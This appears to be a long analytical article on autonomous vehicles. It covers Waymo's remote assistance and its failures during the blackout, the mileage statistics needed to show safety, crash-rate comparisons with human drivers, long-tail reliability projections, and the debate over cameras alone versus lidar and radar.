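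Waymo suspended its service that Saturday evening and resumed it by Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). In the meantime it told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began a software update that gives cars more information about regional power cuts, so that a car at a dark junction can account for the whole district having lost power. The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the episode in March 2026.

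The blackout also took down mobile phone networks. A car that cannot reach a remote assistant has to decide alone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way of emergency crews during an earthquake or a fire. Dark traffic lights are an ordinary hazard that learner drivers have to know how to handle, and a Level 5 car would have to handle them too, even without a phone signal.

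Waymo designed its update for power cuts, and other disruptions can still cause similar problems. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. As they left, Waymo cars blocked junctions and delayed some people for over three hours. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire. Small does not establish whether a shortage of remote assistants contributed.

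### How remote assistance works

In a 2024 blog post, Waymo described how its cars normally get remote help, which it calls "fleet response". When a car reaches a situation it cannot interpret confidently, such as a row of cones that might close one lane or two, it sends a question to an assistant and meanwhile keeps driving or waits. The assistant can watch live video from the car's cameras, view a three-dimensional picture of what the system has detected around the car, and replay the last few moments.

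The assistant then answers the question or suggests a path, for example telling the car to use the right lane because the cones close the left. The car checks this advice against its own sensors and can reject it. It still does all the steering and braking, including stopping for a cyclist who appears just after the assistant replies. The assistant can help with problems that can wait ten seconds but could not prevent a collision half a second away.

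Critics regard remote assistance as hidden human labour behind cars that companies advertise as driverless. Axios wrote of the cars' "remote human overlords", and US senator Ed Markey, who investigated the industry's use of remote staff, objected in particular that some of Waymo's worked in the Philippines. The companies reply that the assistants only advise. They are right under SAE's definitions if the assistants work as Waymo describes.

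The staffing figures also support them. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Even if every assistant were always helping a car, they could help little more than 2 per cent of the fleet at once, so people cannot be secretly driving most of the trips. General Motors' Cruise used more help. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and a Cruise spokesperson told CNBC the company had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

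Waymo's figure covers staffing but not how often the cars request help. The same 70 people could be answering several thousand requests an hour or spending most of their shift waiting. Outsiders would need to know the number of requests per mile, and the share that the car could have resolved alone, to judge how far the system is from driving without help. A request that only confirms what the car was about to do matters much less than one the car needed answered before it could move.

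A small staff also makes a sudden surge in requests dangerous. Suppose each check takes an assistant one minute, so 70 assistants can answer 70 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes and ask for help at one in five, they send 100 requests a minute. The queue then grows by 30 every minute, even if no cars in other cities need help. Waymo could hire more people, but they would have little to do on a normal day. It would be better to teach the cars to ask less often, which Level 5 would require anyway.

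A Level 5 car could use remote assistance only for convenience, such as to learn which hospital entrance the passenger wants. If no one answered, it would still have to drive on as a person would. Under the stricter rule that Atwood apparently set for the bet, even asking that question could count as intervention.

### A car that could go everywhere but doesn't

Waymo may be staying out of some areas for financial reasons rather than because its software can't drive there. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's share of that loss. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October, so it can afford to lose money for some time, but it still has good reason to expand first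 into places where it will lose less.

Empty driving is one of the larger costs. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, even though the state has some of the company's busiest markets. The share would be higher in the countryside. If a farmer 20 miles from the nearest waiting taxi wants a 10-mile ride, the car drives 20 miles to collect her, 10 miles with her and perhaps 30 miles back, so it earns a fare for only 10 of 60 miles. A fleet also needs places to charge and clean its cars, and someone close enough to reach a car that breaks down.

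A company could therefore own a Level 5 car and still offer it only in cities. Private sales would avoid most of the problem, because a buyer in rural Montana keeps the car at home and pays for it regardless of local demand. Manufacturers would then have a strong commercial reason to remove any remaining geographic limits.

With taxis, it is harder to tell whether a limit is commercial or technical. A company confident in its software could settle much of the doubt by letting a passenger in Phoenix book a one-way trip to a small Arizona town that its staff had never mapped, and charging enough to cover the empty drive home.

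## Rare events and the miles needed to show safety

A driver could go for years without meeting a police traffic break, a flooded street or a whole district where the traffic lights are out, but a fleet that covers millions of miles a week meets these regularly. This long tail of rare situations makes a Level 5 car hard to build. Proving the car safe is also hard, because the worst crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car can go a long way without one.

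### A small model of the long tail

A hypothetical fleet drives 100 million miles and meets each of 50 common situations, such as another car cutting in, once every 1,000 miles, for a total of 5 million encounters. Its engineers have had plenty of examples to work with, so the cars crash in only one of every 10 million encounters. On average, the common situations cause half a crash.

The fleet also meets 10,000 rare situations, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry or a horse loose on a slip road, each once every 10 million miles. Together these make up 100,000 encounters, about 2 per cent of the total. But if the cars crash in one of every 1,000 of these encounters, rare situations cause 100 crashes, more than 99 per cent of all crashes. If engineers made the cars handle 100 of the rare situations perfectly, they would prevent one crash.

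Collecting examples is slow too. After its first 10 million miles, the fleet would still not have encountered about 3,700 of the 10,000 situations. After 50 million miles, only about 70 would be left, but real rare situations don't run out this way, and some come up only once in a billion miles. A Level 5 car therefore has to cope with situations that nobody recorded in advance.

### How many miles without a death

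Suppose a car has a small chance *r* of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, so *r* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the car would drive *n* miles without a fatal crash less than 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

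In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied an equivalent formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

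That would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone.

The target has hardly changed since. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a target of 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* has the latest rate, 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives 294 million. The full-year rate is the better benchmark because the early months tend to have fewer deaths per mile. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for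 the year.

The number of miles needed depends more on the choice of benchmark than on the year. In 2024, 28 motorcyclists died per 100 million miles ridden, compared with 0.78 passenger-car occupants per 100 million miles driven, according to TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). A company that wanted to show its passengers were as safe as people in ordinary cars would need to drive about 384 million miles without a passenger's death. Kalra and Paddock kept motorcyclists in their benchmark, partly because some riders might switch to driverless cars.

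### Waymo's record on deaths

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance the formula requires, but the formula applies only to a record without deaths. In August, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's figures up to June imply three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo does not publish deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison.

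When a record includes fatal crashes, the Poisson distribution gives the right upper bound. It describes how often each count of rare, independent events occurs when the average is known. The upper bound is the average at which the observed count or a lower one would occur only 5 per cent of the time. The table gives this bound for every number of fatal crashes that is consistent with Waymo's June figures.

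| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 431 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 572 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 705 million |

Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo would barely have driven enough miles to show that its cars matched the 2025 death rate. With one fatal crash, it could not rule out a rate well above that. One fatal crash in that distance is a rate of about 0.37, so the record is no evidence that Waymo's cars are deadlier than human drivers, but it is too short to show whether they are safer.

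The comparison is also unfair to Waymo. The table counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it, while the national rate counts deaths. If two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, even though two cars were in a fatal crash. A fair benchmark would count both cars, so it would be higher than 1.10.

### Crashes that are common enough to compare

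Injuries and airbag deployments are frequent enough to support much firmer conclusions. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require it to file, and builds its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out motorways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

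| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Chance can affect a count that small considerably, but the 95 per cent Poisson interval for the reduction is still 85 to 99 per cent.

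These figures update Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues. The study covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent rarer than the human benchmark, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82 per cent rarer. The largest reduction, 96 per cent, was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

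Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions. Up to June 2026 its cars had 88 that injured someone, nearly half of all its injury crashes, against an expected 169. In most of them, other drivers probably ran into Waymo's cars. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported a separate study in which Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

That study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, so it partly answers the complaint that Waymo assesses its own safety. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles in the study period, and human drivers in the same places drove 222 billion.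 The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher.

San Francisco's weaker result may reflect how crashes are recorded more than how the cars drive. If the city's police record fewer minor crashes, its human drivers look safer than they are. TechSpot noted that a higher share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, even though its cars have sensors that do not need visible light. But taxis may do more of their driving at night, which the share does not account for.

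Critics have also questioned how Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes. Based on a national estimate, Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, though it acknowledges that the figure may vary by city. Without the adjustment, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for airbags and serious injuries, so those probably understate its advantage.

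Empty cars could also bias the results, since nobody inside them can be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and its airbag figures show the same 82 per cent reduction. It also counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

A harder objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo is better than a careful person. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the average driver, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational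 Design Domain Shift* (2026). Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, but this is only a partial check because the drivers of those cars can still be drunk.

All these rates rely on mileage totals from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using them by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports. Junction and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, which is consistent with the findings of Kusano and colleagues but doesn't show how often either group crashes.

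There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the city streets they serve. But the crash figures leave out failures that don't cause a collision, such as when a robotaxi blocks a junction for an hour during a power cut or drives through a closed motorway lane.

### Why city miles do not cover every road

Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate to calculate their 275 million miles because they were considering a car that could drive everywhere. Waymo drove nearly as far, 271.3 million miles, but only in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so those miles cannot show that a Level 5 car would be safe.

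A statistical bound applies only to the kind of driving that produced it. Suppose a car crashes a tenth as often as a person on dry roads but ten times as often on snow, and 5 per cent of all driving is on snow. If people crash equally often on both surfaces, the car would have about 40 per cent fewer crashes overall, but someone on a snowy road in Minnesota would still be far safer driving themselves. A company that had driven only in Phoenix would measure a 90 per cent reduction and have no data on snow.

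Waymo acknowledges that its figures and benchmarks include no appreciable snowfall. Both also exclude motorways, so the roadworks failures that led California to ban its cars from motorways in November 2026 did not affect the reductions it reports. Human drivers' injury-crash rates also vary between Waymo's cities, and San Francisco's is more than three times as high as Phoenix's, so Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

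Insurers face the same problem when a fleet enters a new city or starts using a new type of road. To set a price, they must decide how much weight to give the fleet's earlier record. Actuaries call this weight credibility, which gives *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* its name.

Developers can create some rare situations on purpose instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a freely available Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about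 once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

Simulated tests are very good at exposing a bad system, and they can do so without millions of miles of driving. Liu and colleagues also used them to find dangerous situations they had not known about. The tests are less convincing as proof that a good system is safe everywhere, because a simulator contains only what its designers put into it or let it generate.

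### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has a rule of thumb for how long the remaining improvement might take. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the work a "march of nines". A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has one nine, a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has two, and 99.9 per cent makes three. Each added nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, and Karpathy said that "every single nine is the same amount of work".

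Impressive demonstrations are therefore poor evidence of a finished product. Karpathy had a flawless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. But one perfect trip cannot show whether a car fails once in 100 trips or once in a million, a difference of four nines. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. He also said that self-driving was still "nowhere near done", and by "done" he meant self-driving on such a scale that people no longer need a licence.

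The long tail is one reason to expect something like this pattern. Once engineers have fixed the common failures, the remaining ones come from rarer situations, and a situation ten times rarer takes ten times as many miles to find. Waymo's driverless total grew from 170.7 million miles to 271.3 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate it would grow tenfold about every two and a half years, close to the slower end of Karpathy's estimate for Tesla.

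Some in the industry expect faster progress. At a conference in October 2026, Cao Xudong, chief executive of the Chinese driving-software supplier Momenta, claimed that driving capability had improved tenfold every two years, and a hundredfold over the past four. He predicted that it would now improve tenfold every year (段, 2026, *自动驾驶时间表渐明*). Cao was describing the kind of product his company sells.

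The table applies Cao's two rates to an imaginary car that can already attempt any road in the country. The goal is a million miles per serious mistake, about three times the distance American drivers average between police-reported crashes. The starting points are hypothetical, and time is counted from December 2026.

| Miles between serious mistakes at the start | Tenfold gains needed | Goal reached at two years per gain | Goal reached at one year per gain |
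|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | December 2034 | December 2030 |
| 1,000 | 3 | December 2032 | December 2029 |
| 10,000 | 2 | December 2030 | December 2028 |

At the pace Cao claims for the past, the car misses the Carmack–Atwood deadline of 1 January 2030 from every starting point. At the pace he predicts, a car that now goes 1,000 miles between serious mistakes would reach the goal a few weeks before the deadline, leaving almost no time for approval and a public launch. The same car would reach the goal between late 2031 and mid-2034 at Karpathy's rate for Tesla.

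The projection's inputs are uncertain. Cao gives no unit for "capability", and a tenfold gain on motorways in Shanghai may not be a tenfold gain on farm tracks. "The same amount of work" can also take different amounts of time, since a company can hire more people or buy more computing power. The table is most useful for showing how much the projected date depends on the starting point. Each tenfold error in the first column moves the date by one or two years, and a company's best figures usually come from roads it knows well.

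### Whether more data and larger models are enough

Predicting steady progress in reliability assumes that the methods that added the last nine (going from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example) will also add the next. In 2022, Carmack considered both the view that enough recorded driving would cover almost every situation and the view that the rare remaining cases might require general intelligence. Companies are now spending billions on different approaches to this problem.

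Tesla and the start-ups Wayve and Waabi train driving systems *end to end*. A single neural network, a program that learns from examples, takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Older designs divide the work among separate programs, such as one that finds pedestrians and another that reads traffic lights. Supporters of end-to-end training argue that engineers can never write enough rules for the long tail of rare events. A network that has learned from a huge variety of driving can pick up patterns nobody thought to program, and may apply them on streets it has never seen. The companies say their systems are capable of humanlike reasoning.

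Waymo disputed this in August 2026. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, still produce made-up output. A chatbot's user can ask again, but a car can't undo what it has just done. Waymo has moved from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones. It also tried pure end-to-end systems, but Thirumalai said they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. He added that better AI cannot compensate for poor sensors or missing maps.

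Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, which gives its argument weight. But it also has an interest in the conclusion. As Axios pointed out, a standard that demands years of testing and detailed maps would favour Waymo, which already has both. Waymo's method also still doesn't handle every rare event. Three months after Thirumalai's interview, three of its cars drove into a closed section of motorway.

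Karpathy thought Tesla had the more scalable approach and expected the industry to end up looking more like Tesla than Waymo. But Patel also suggested to him that modern AI models supply common sense about unfamiliar scenes "for free", so moving to a new city should no longer take a decade. Karpathy was not sure he agreed, and did not think the models had "magical generalization" out of the box.

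The disagreement is about how a system performs in a situation unlike anything in its training data. If rare situations are mostly new combinations of familiar parts, such as cones, a lorry and someone waving, more data should help a system handle them. Some also require the driver to work out why other people are behaving as they are. Motorists can respond correctly to their first traffic break because they know what police officers do, and they learned most of that from living among people rather than from driving.

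A car may not need to interpret everything it encounters, though. If it can detect that a situation is beyond its abilities, it can turn round or stop somewhere safe. But a car that often did this where competent human drivers would carry on would not be Level 5, however safe it was.

A company could narrow the dispute by excluding one category of driving from a system's training, such as snow or every street in one city. It could then measure how often the system failed in that category, and whether larger models and more data from other driving reduced the failures. A steep fall in the failure rate would support the companies relying on data. If the rate barely moved until engineers added examples from the excluded category, the next unfamiliar condition would probably need its own examples too.

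General-purpose AI has advanced quickly since 2025, which strengthens the case for a faster route. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, August 2025) described EMMA, a Waymo research system built on a large model that handles both text and images. Training with EMMA improved object detection and road mapping. But EMMA was expensive to run, could take in only a few camera frames at a time and did not use lidar or radar. Better models and cheaper computing can remove limits like the first two. Karpathy's doubts about generalisation date from October 2025, and the models he had in mind are no longer the best. If driving everywhere requires something close to general intelligence, that is less reason to expect a long wait now than when Carmack made his bet.

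Progress in AI helps less with the other obstacles. A car has to react within a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, so a model that reasons well but needs a minute in a data centre can't yet drive one. Stronger models could help indirectly by searching recorded driving for rare events and generating realistic simulations of them.

A more capable system needs no fewer miles to prove itself on the road. Thirumalai told Mathews that he would accept a different design once someone had matched Waymo's safety at Waymo's scale, which now means hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo would face the same requirement if it switched to a single end-to-end network. Its safety figures pool results from many software versions, which is reasonable while each version resembles the last, but it could not simply credit the new system with the old one's 271 million miles.

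## Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Waymo believes that better AI cannot compensate for poor sensors. Tesla, whose cars use only cameras to sense the road, disagrees. The choice of sensors affects how much a Level 5 car would cost and how safely it could drive, but it makes no difference to the Carmack–Atwood bet.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. Lidar and radar can't distinguish a red light from a green one, so Waymo's cars need cameras too. But an image doesn't record distance, so a small car nearby and a large one further away can fill the same pixels.

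Lidar measures distance directly by timing a laser pulse's trip to an object and back. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so a pulse that returns after 400 billionths of a second has bounced off something 60 metres away. By sending out hundreds of thousands of pulses a second in different directions, lidar builds a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings that is usually accurate to a few centimetres.

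Radar does much the same with radio waves, and it also measures speed. Waves that bounce off an approaching object come back at a slightly higher frequency, which is the Doppler effect. Radar can therefore detect that the car ahead is braking before the gap has visibly shrunk. But its picture is much coarser than lidar's. A conventional car radar has trouble telling a stopped lorry from a bridge or a metal sign, so engineers have often programmed cars to ignore many stationary reflections.

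### How a network estimates distance from images

Without lidar or radar, the software has to infer distance from camera images. An object appears in slightly different positions in the images from two side-by-side cameras, and the shift is larger for nearby objects. One moving camera produces similar shifts from frame to frame, but they are smallest straight ahead, where distance matters most at high speed.

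Apparent size is another clue to distance. If an object is *W* metres wide and covers *w* pixels, its distance is *fW*/*w*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose *f* is 1,000 and the object is a car 1.8 metres wide. At 50 metres, the car covers 36 pixels. If the software counts 35, it puts the car at 51 metres, a harmless error. At 100 metres, the car covers 18 pixels, and the same one-pixel mistake puts it at 106 metres. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error. The method also depends on knowing *W*, which is unknown for unfamiliar objects such as debris fallen from a lorry.

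Engineers train a neural network to learn these rules from images paired with measured distances, often from test cars that carry lidar. Tesla has used such cars. A network can also learn without measured distances. It estimates the depth of every point in one video frame, uses those estimates to predict the next frame, and adjusts itself based on the error in its prediction. Either way, it learns to judge distance from perspective, shadows and the spot where a tyre meets the road.

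Many newer systems also estimate the probability that each small block of space around the car is occupied. This helps the car avoid objects the software cannot identify. But the estimates depend on patterns learned in training, so they can be wrong for unusual objects. By contrast, a lidar pulse reflects off an overturned trailer even if the software has never encountered one.

### Where each sensor fails

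| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun or glare | Can lose all detail in part of the image | Mostly unaffected, with some loss of range facing the sun | Unaffected |
| Darkness | Depends on headlights and street lighting | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Fog or dust | Loses contrast, then range | Droplets and dust scatter the pulses, so range falls | Little affected |
| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens blur the image | Shorter range and some false reflections | Slightly shorter range |
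| Spray from other vehicles | Can hide the vehicle ahead | Can register the spray as a solid object | Little affected |
| Dirt, slush or ice on the sensor | Loses part or all of the view | Loses part or all of the view | Tolerates thin dirt, but wet snow and ice can block it |

Lidar helps most in glare and darkness. Thick fog weakens lidar as well as cameras. Radar works best in fog but gives the least detail. If a Waymo's cameras failed completely, its other sensors might help it stop without hitting anything, but the car could not read traffic lights.

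### The case for cameras alone

Vision-only driving is older than Tesla. In 1998 a University of Parma car called ARGO drove some 1,200 miles around Italy with two inexpensive cameras, steering itself for about 94 per cent of the distance. A person was at the wheel throughout, and most of the route was motorway.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 and said it was expensive and unnecessary, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*. Tesla's cars still had radar then. The company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021 and dropped its short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022.

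The simplest argument for using cameras alone is that people drive by sight. Signs, signals, brake lights and lane markings are made to be seen, so a camera can pick up almost everything a driver is supposed to notice. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car a company sells, including those whose owners never pay for automation.

That gives Tesla a very large fleet for collecting data on rare events. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. More than three-quarters of Tesla's new cars in North America came with a subscription. A fleet that size can encounter a once-in-a-billion-miles event many times a year. Carmack had this advantage in mind when he wondered whether Tesla could collect enough data.

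Musk also argues that conflicting sensors create more risk than a single type of sensor does. For example, radar may detect something solid ahead while the cameras show an open road under a bridge. A car that follows the radar may then brake hard on a motorway for no reason. If it follows the cameras instead, the radar has contributed nothing, and engineers have spent time writing rules for ignoring it.

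Supporters of the vision-only approach can also cite Waymo's recent failures. All three cars that drove into the roadworks on Route 101 carried lidar, which presumably detected the cones and barriers. If so, the error was in interpreting those objects, and measuring them better would not have helped.

### The case for several sensors

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued against relying on cameras alone for driverless cars that should be far safer than human drivers. In an August 2026 talk at a school for start-up founders, he said that weak sensing produces a safety curve that "flattens out way too early". He agreed that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product, or for a system meant only to roughly match human drivers.

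A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a camera-only car's software mistakes cause 100 crashes per 100 million miles, and poor sensing causes another 5. A second car has the same software, but its lidar and radar cut the crashes from poor sensing to 0.5. Engineers then improve both cars' software three times, each time cutting the crashes from software mistakes by a factor of ten.

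| Software | Crashes per 100 million miles, cameras only | Crashes per 100 million miles, all three sensors |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 105 | 100.5 |
| 10 times better | 15 | 10.5 |
| 100 times better | 6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 times better | 5.1 | 0.6 |

The two cars' crash rates are too close to tell apart at the start, but by the end the camera-only car crashes more than eight times as often, and further work on its software barely helps. This fits Dolgov's warning that camera-only systems may improve quickly and then level off before they are good enough.

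The conclusion depends on how many crashes poor sensing causes, and the press reports of his talk give no figure. If human drivers had 50 crashes over the same distance, the camera-only car in the model would still be about ten times safer. Engineers can also reduce crashes from poor sensing without adding sensors, by making the car slow down when it detects that it cannot see far enough, as a careful driver would. A car that can see 30 metres into fog can stop in time from 30 miles per hour but not from 65. Tesla adjusted how FSD controls its speed in bad weather in version 15, released in November 2026.

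Dolgov also gave examples from Waymo's testing. During a dust storm in Phoenix, lidar detected a pedestrian who was barely visible in the camera images. If a leaf or branch blocks a camera, a second kind of sensor still covers that direction. Waymo chose these examples, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Cameras, lidar and radar are "not backups to each other," he said, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, because each contributes something the others lack. Waymo processes each sensor's data separately before combining the results. If lidar and a camera disagree about a lorry's distance, the software can give more weight to lidar, which is more precise. A disagreement over whether anything is there is harder to resolve, but it shows that one of the sensors is wrong, a warning that a car with only cameras would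 not get.

Musk's position on radar has been less absolute than his position on lidar. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the car site Electrek, he wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone. He objected that no satisfactory radar existed. According to the same summary, Tesla engineers had warned him that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Tesla later tried its own more precise radar in some Model S and Model X cars but gave that up too, on the grounds that it added more noise than useful signal.

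### How far the human analogy goes

Human drivers prove that driving by sight is possible, but not that a particular set of cameras and a particular computer can do it.

Human eyes are better than cameras in some ways. A driver dazzled by low sun can squint, lower the visor or move their head, while a camera fixed behind the windscreen can only adjust its exposure. Good eyesight also resolves about a sixtieth of a degree at the centre of view. The camera in the earlier example has about 17 pixels per degree, so it is less than a third as sharp. Lenses with a narrower field of view and sensors with more pixels can close that gap. But a car's cameras cover every direction at once, and they keep recording the road when a driver might be looking at a phone.

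The larger difference between human drivers and camera-only cars is in how they interpret visual information. A person who glimpses a shape through rain can often tell that it is a cyclist from how it moves and where it is. Even if a car's cameras matched human eyes, it would still need software that could make the same inference. AI has been improving quickly at this, so the analogy with human drivers is more persuasive in 2026 than it was when Tesla removed radar from its cars.

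A vision-only car that waited out a dust storm could still be Level 5, since people cannot drive where they cannot see. Dolgov's argument is about how safe the car has to be, which the levels do not measure.

A camera-only car might also be much safer than the average human driver even if it saw no better, because it would never be drunk, tired or distracted. But being as safe as the average driver may not be enough. Roughly 36,000 people a year die on American roads, and a company whose cars were only that safe would be responsible for a share of those deaths. If glare caused many of the crashes, the company would have to explain why it had left out a sensor that works in glare.

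### What lidar costs now

In the early 2010s, the rotating lidar on the roof of a typical research car cost about $75,000, more than most cars. At that price, Musk's objection made sense for any car meant for sale to ordinary drivers.

Lidar has since become a mass-market part in China. Hesai, one of the largest makers, announced in late 2024 that it would sell its ATX unit for under $200. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated, puts the cost of lidar in the thousands of yuan (from about $150 upwards) and says that cars selling for around 100,000 yuan ($15,000) now have it.

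Those prices are for a single unit on a car with driver assistance. A robotaxi needs several units, some with a longer range, as well as wiring, cleaning equipment and more computing power. Suppose all that comes to $5,000 and the taxi lasts 200,000 miles. The extra sensing then costs 2.5 cents a mile, a small part of any fare. At $75,000, it would have cost 37.5 cents a mile. Dolgov called the cost of lidar "a number that has a fairly short shelf life", and it is no longer a strong reason to leave lidar out of a taxi.

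Cheap lidar also weakens the argument from data. When lidar was expensive, a company had to choose between a few well-equipped cars and a large fleet with cameras. A Chinese manufacturer can now sell hundreds of thousands of cars that record both camera and lidar data. Tesla still leads in the number of cars already on the road, but adding lidar to the more than ten million it has delivered would cost far more than fitting it in the factory.

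### Tesla's record with a driver watching

FSD (Supervised) is Level 2, so its crash record reflects both the system and the person who is supposed to correct it. Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Both numbers were monthly records. They cover FSD and Tesla's older Autopilot, and they do not show who was at fault.

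*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculated that crashes have risen faster than miles, so wider use of the system may not explain the whole increase. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes in which airbags deployed rose 160 per cent on motorways, to 536, and 186 per cent elsewhere, to 414. Part of the overall rise may come from a shift towards harder driving, since the share of FSD miles away from motorways grew from 36 to 42 per cent in about a year. Tesla claims that cars using FSD have about a ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. Even if that is right, the figure is for cars supervised by an attentive person.

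Outsiders have trouble checking either claim. Hill and Parkinson (2026) pointed out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions hide much of the federal crash records from the public.

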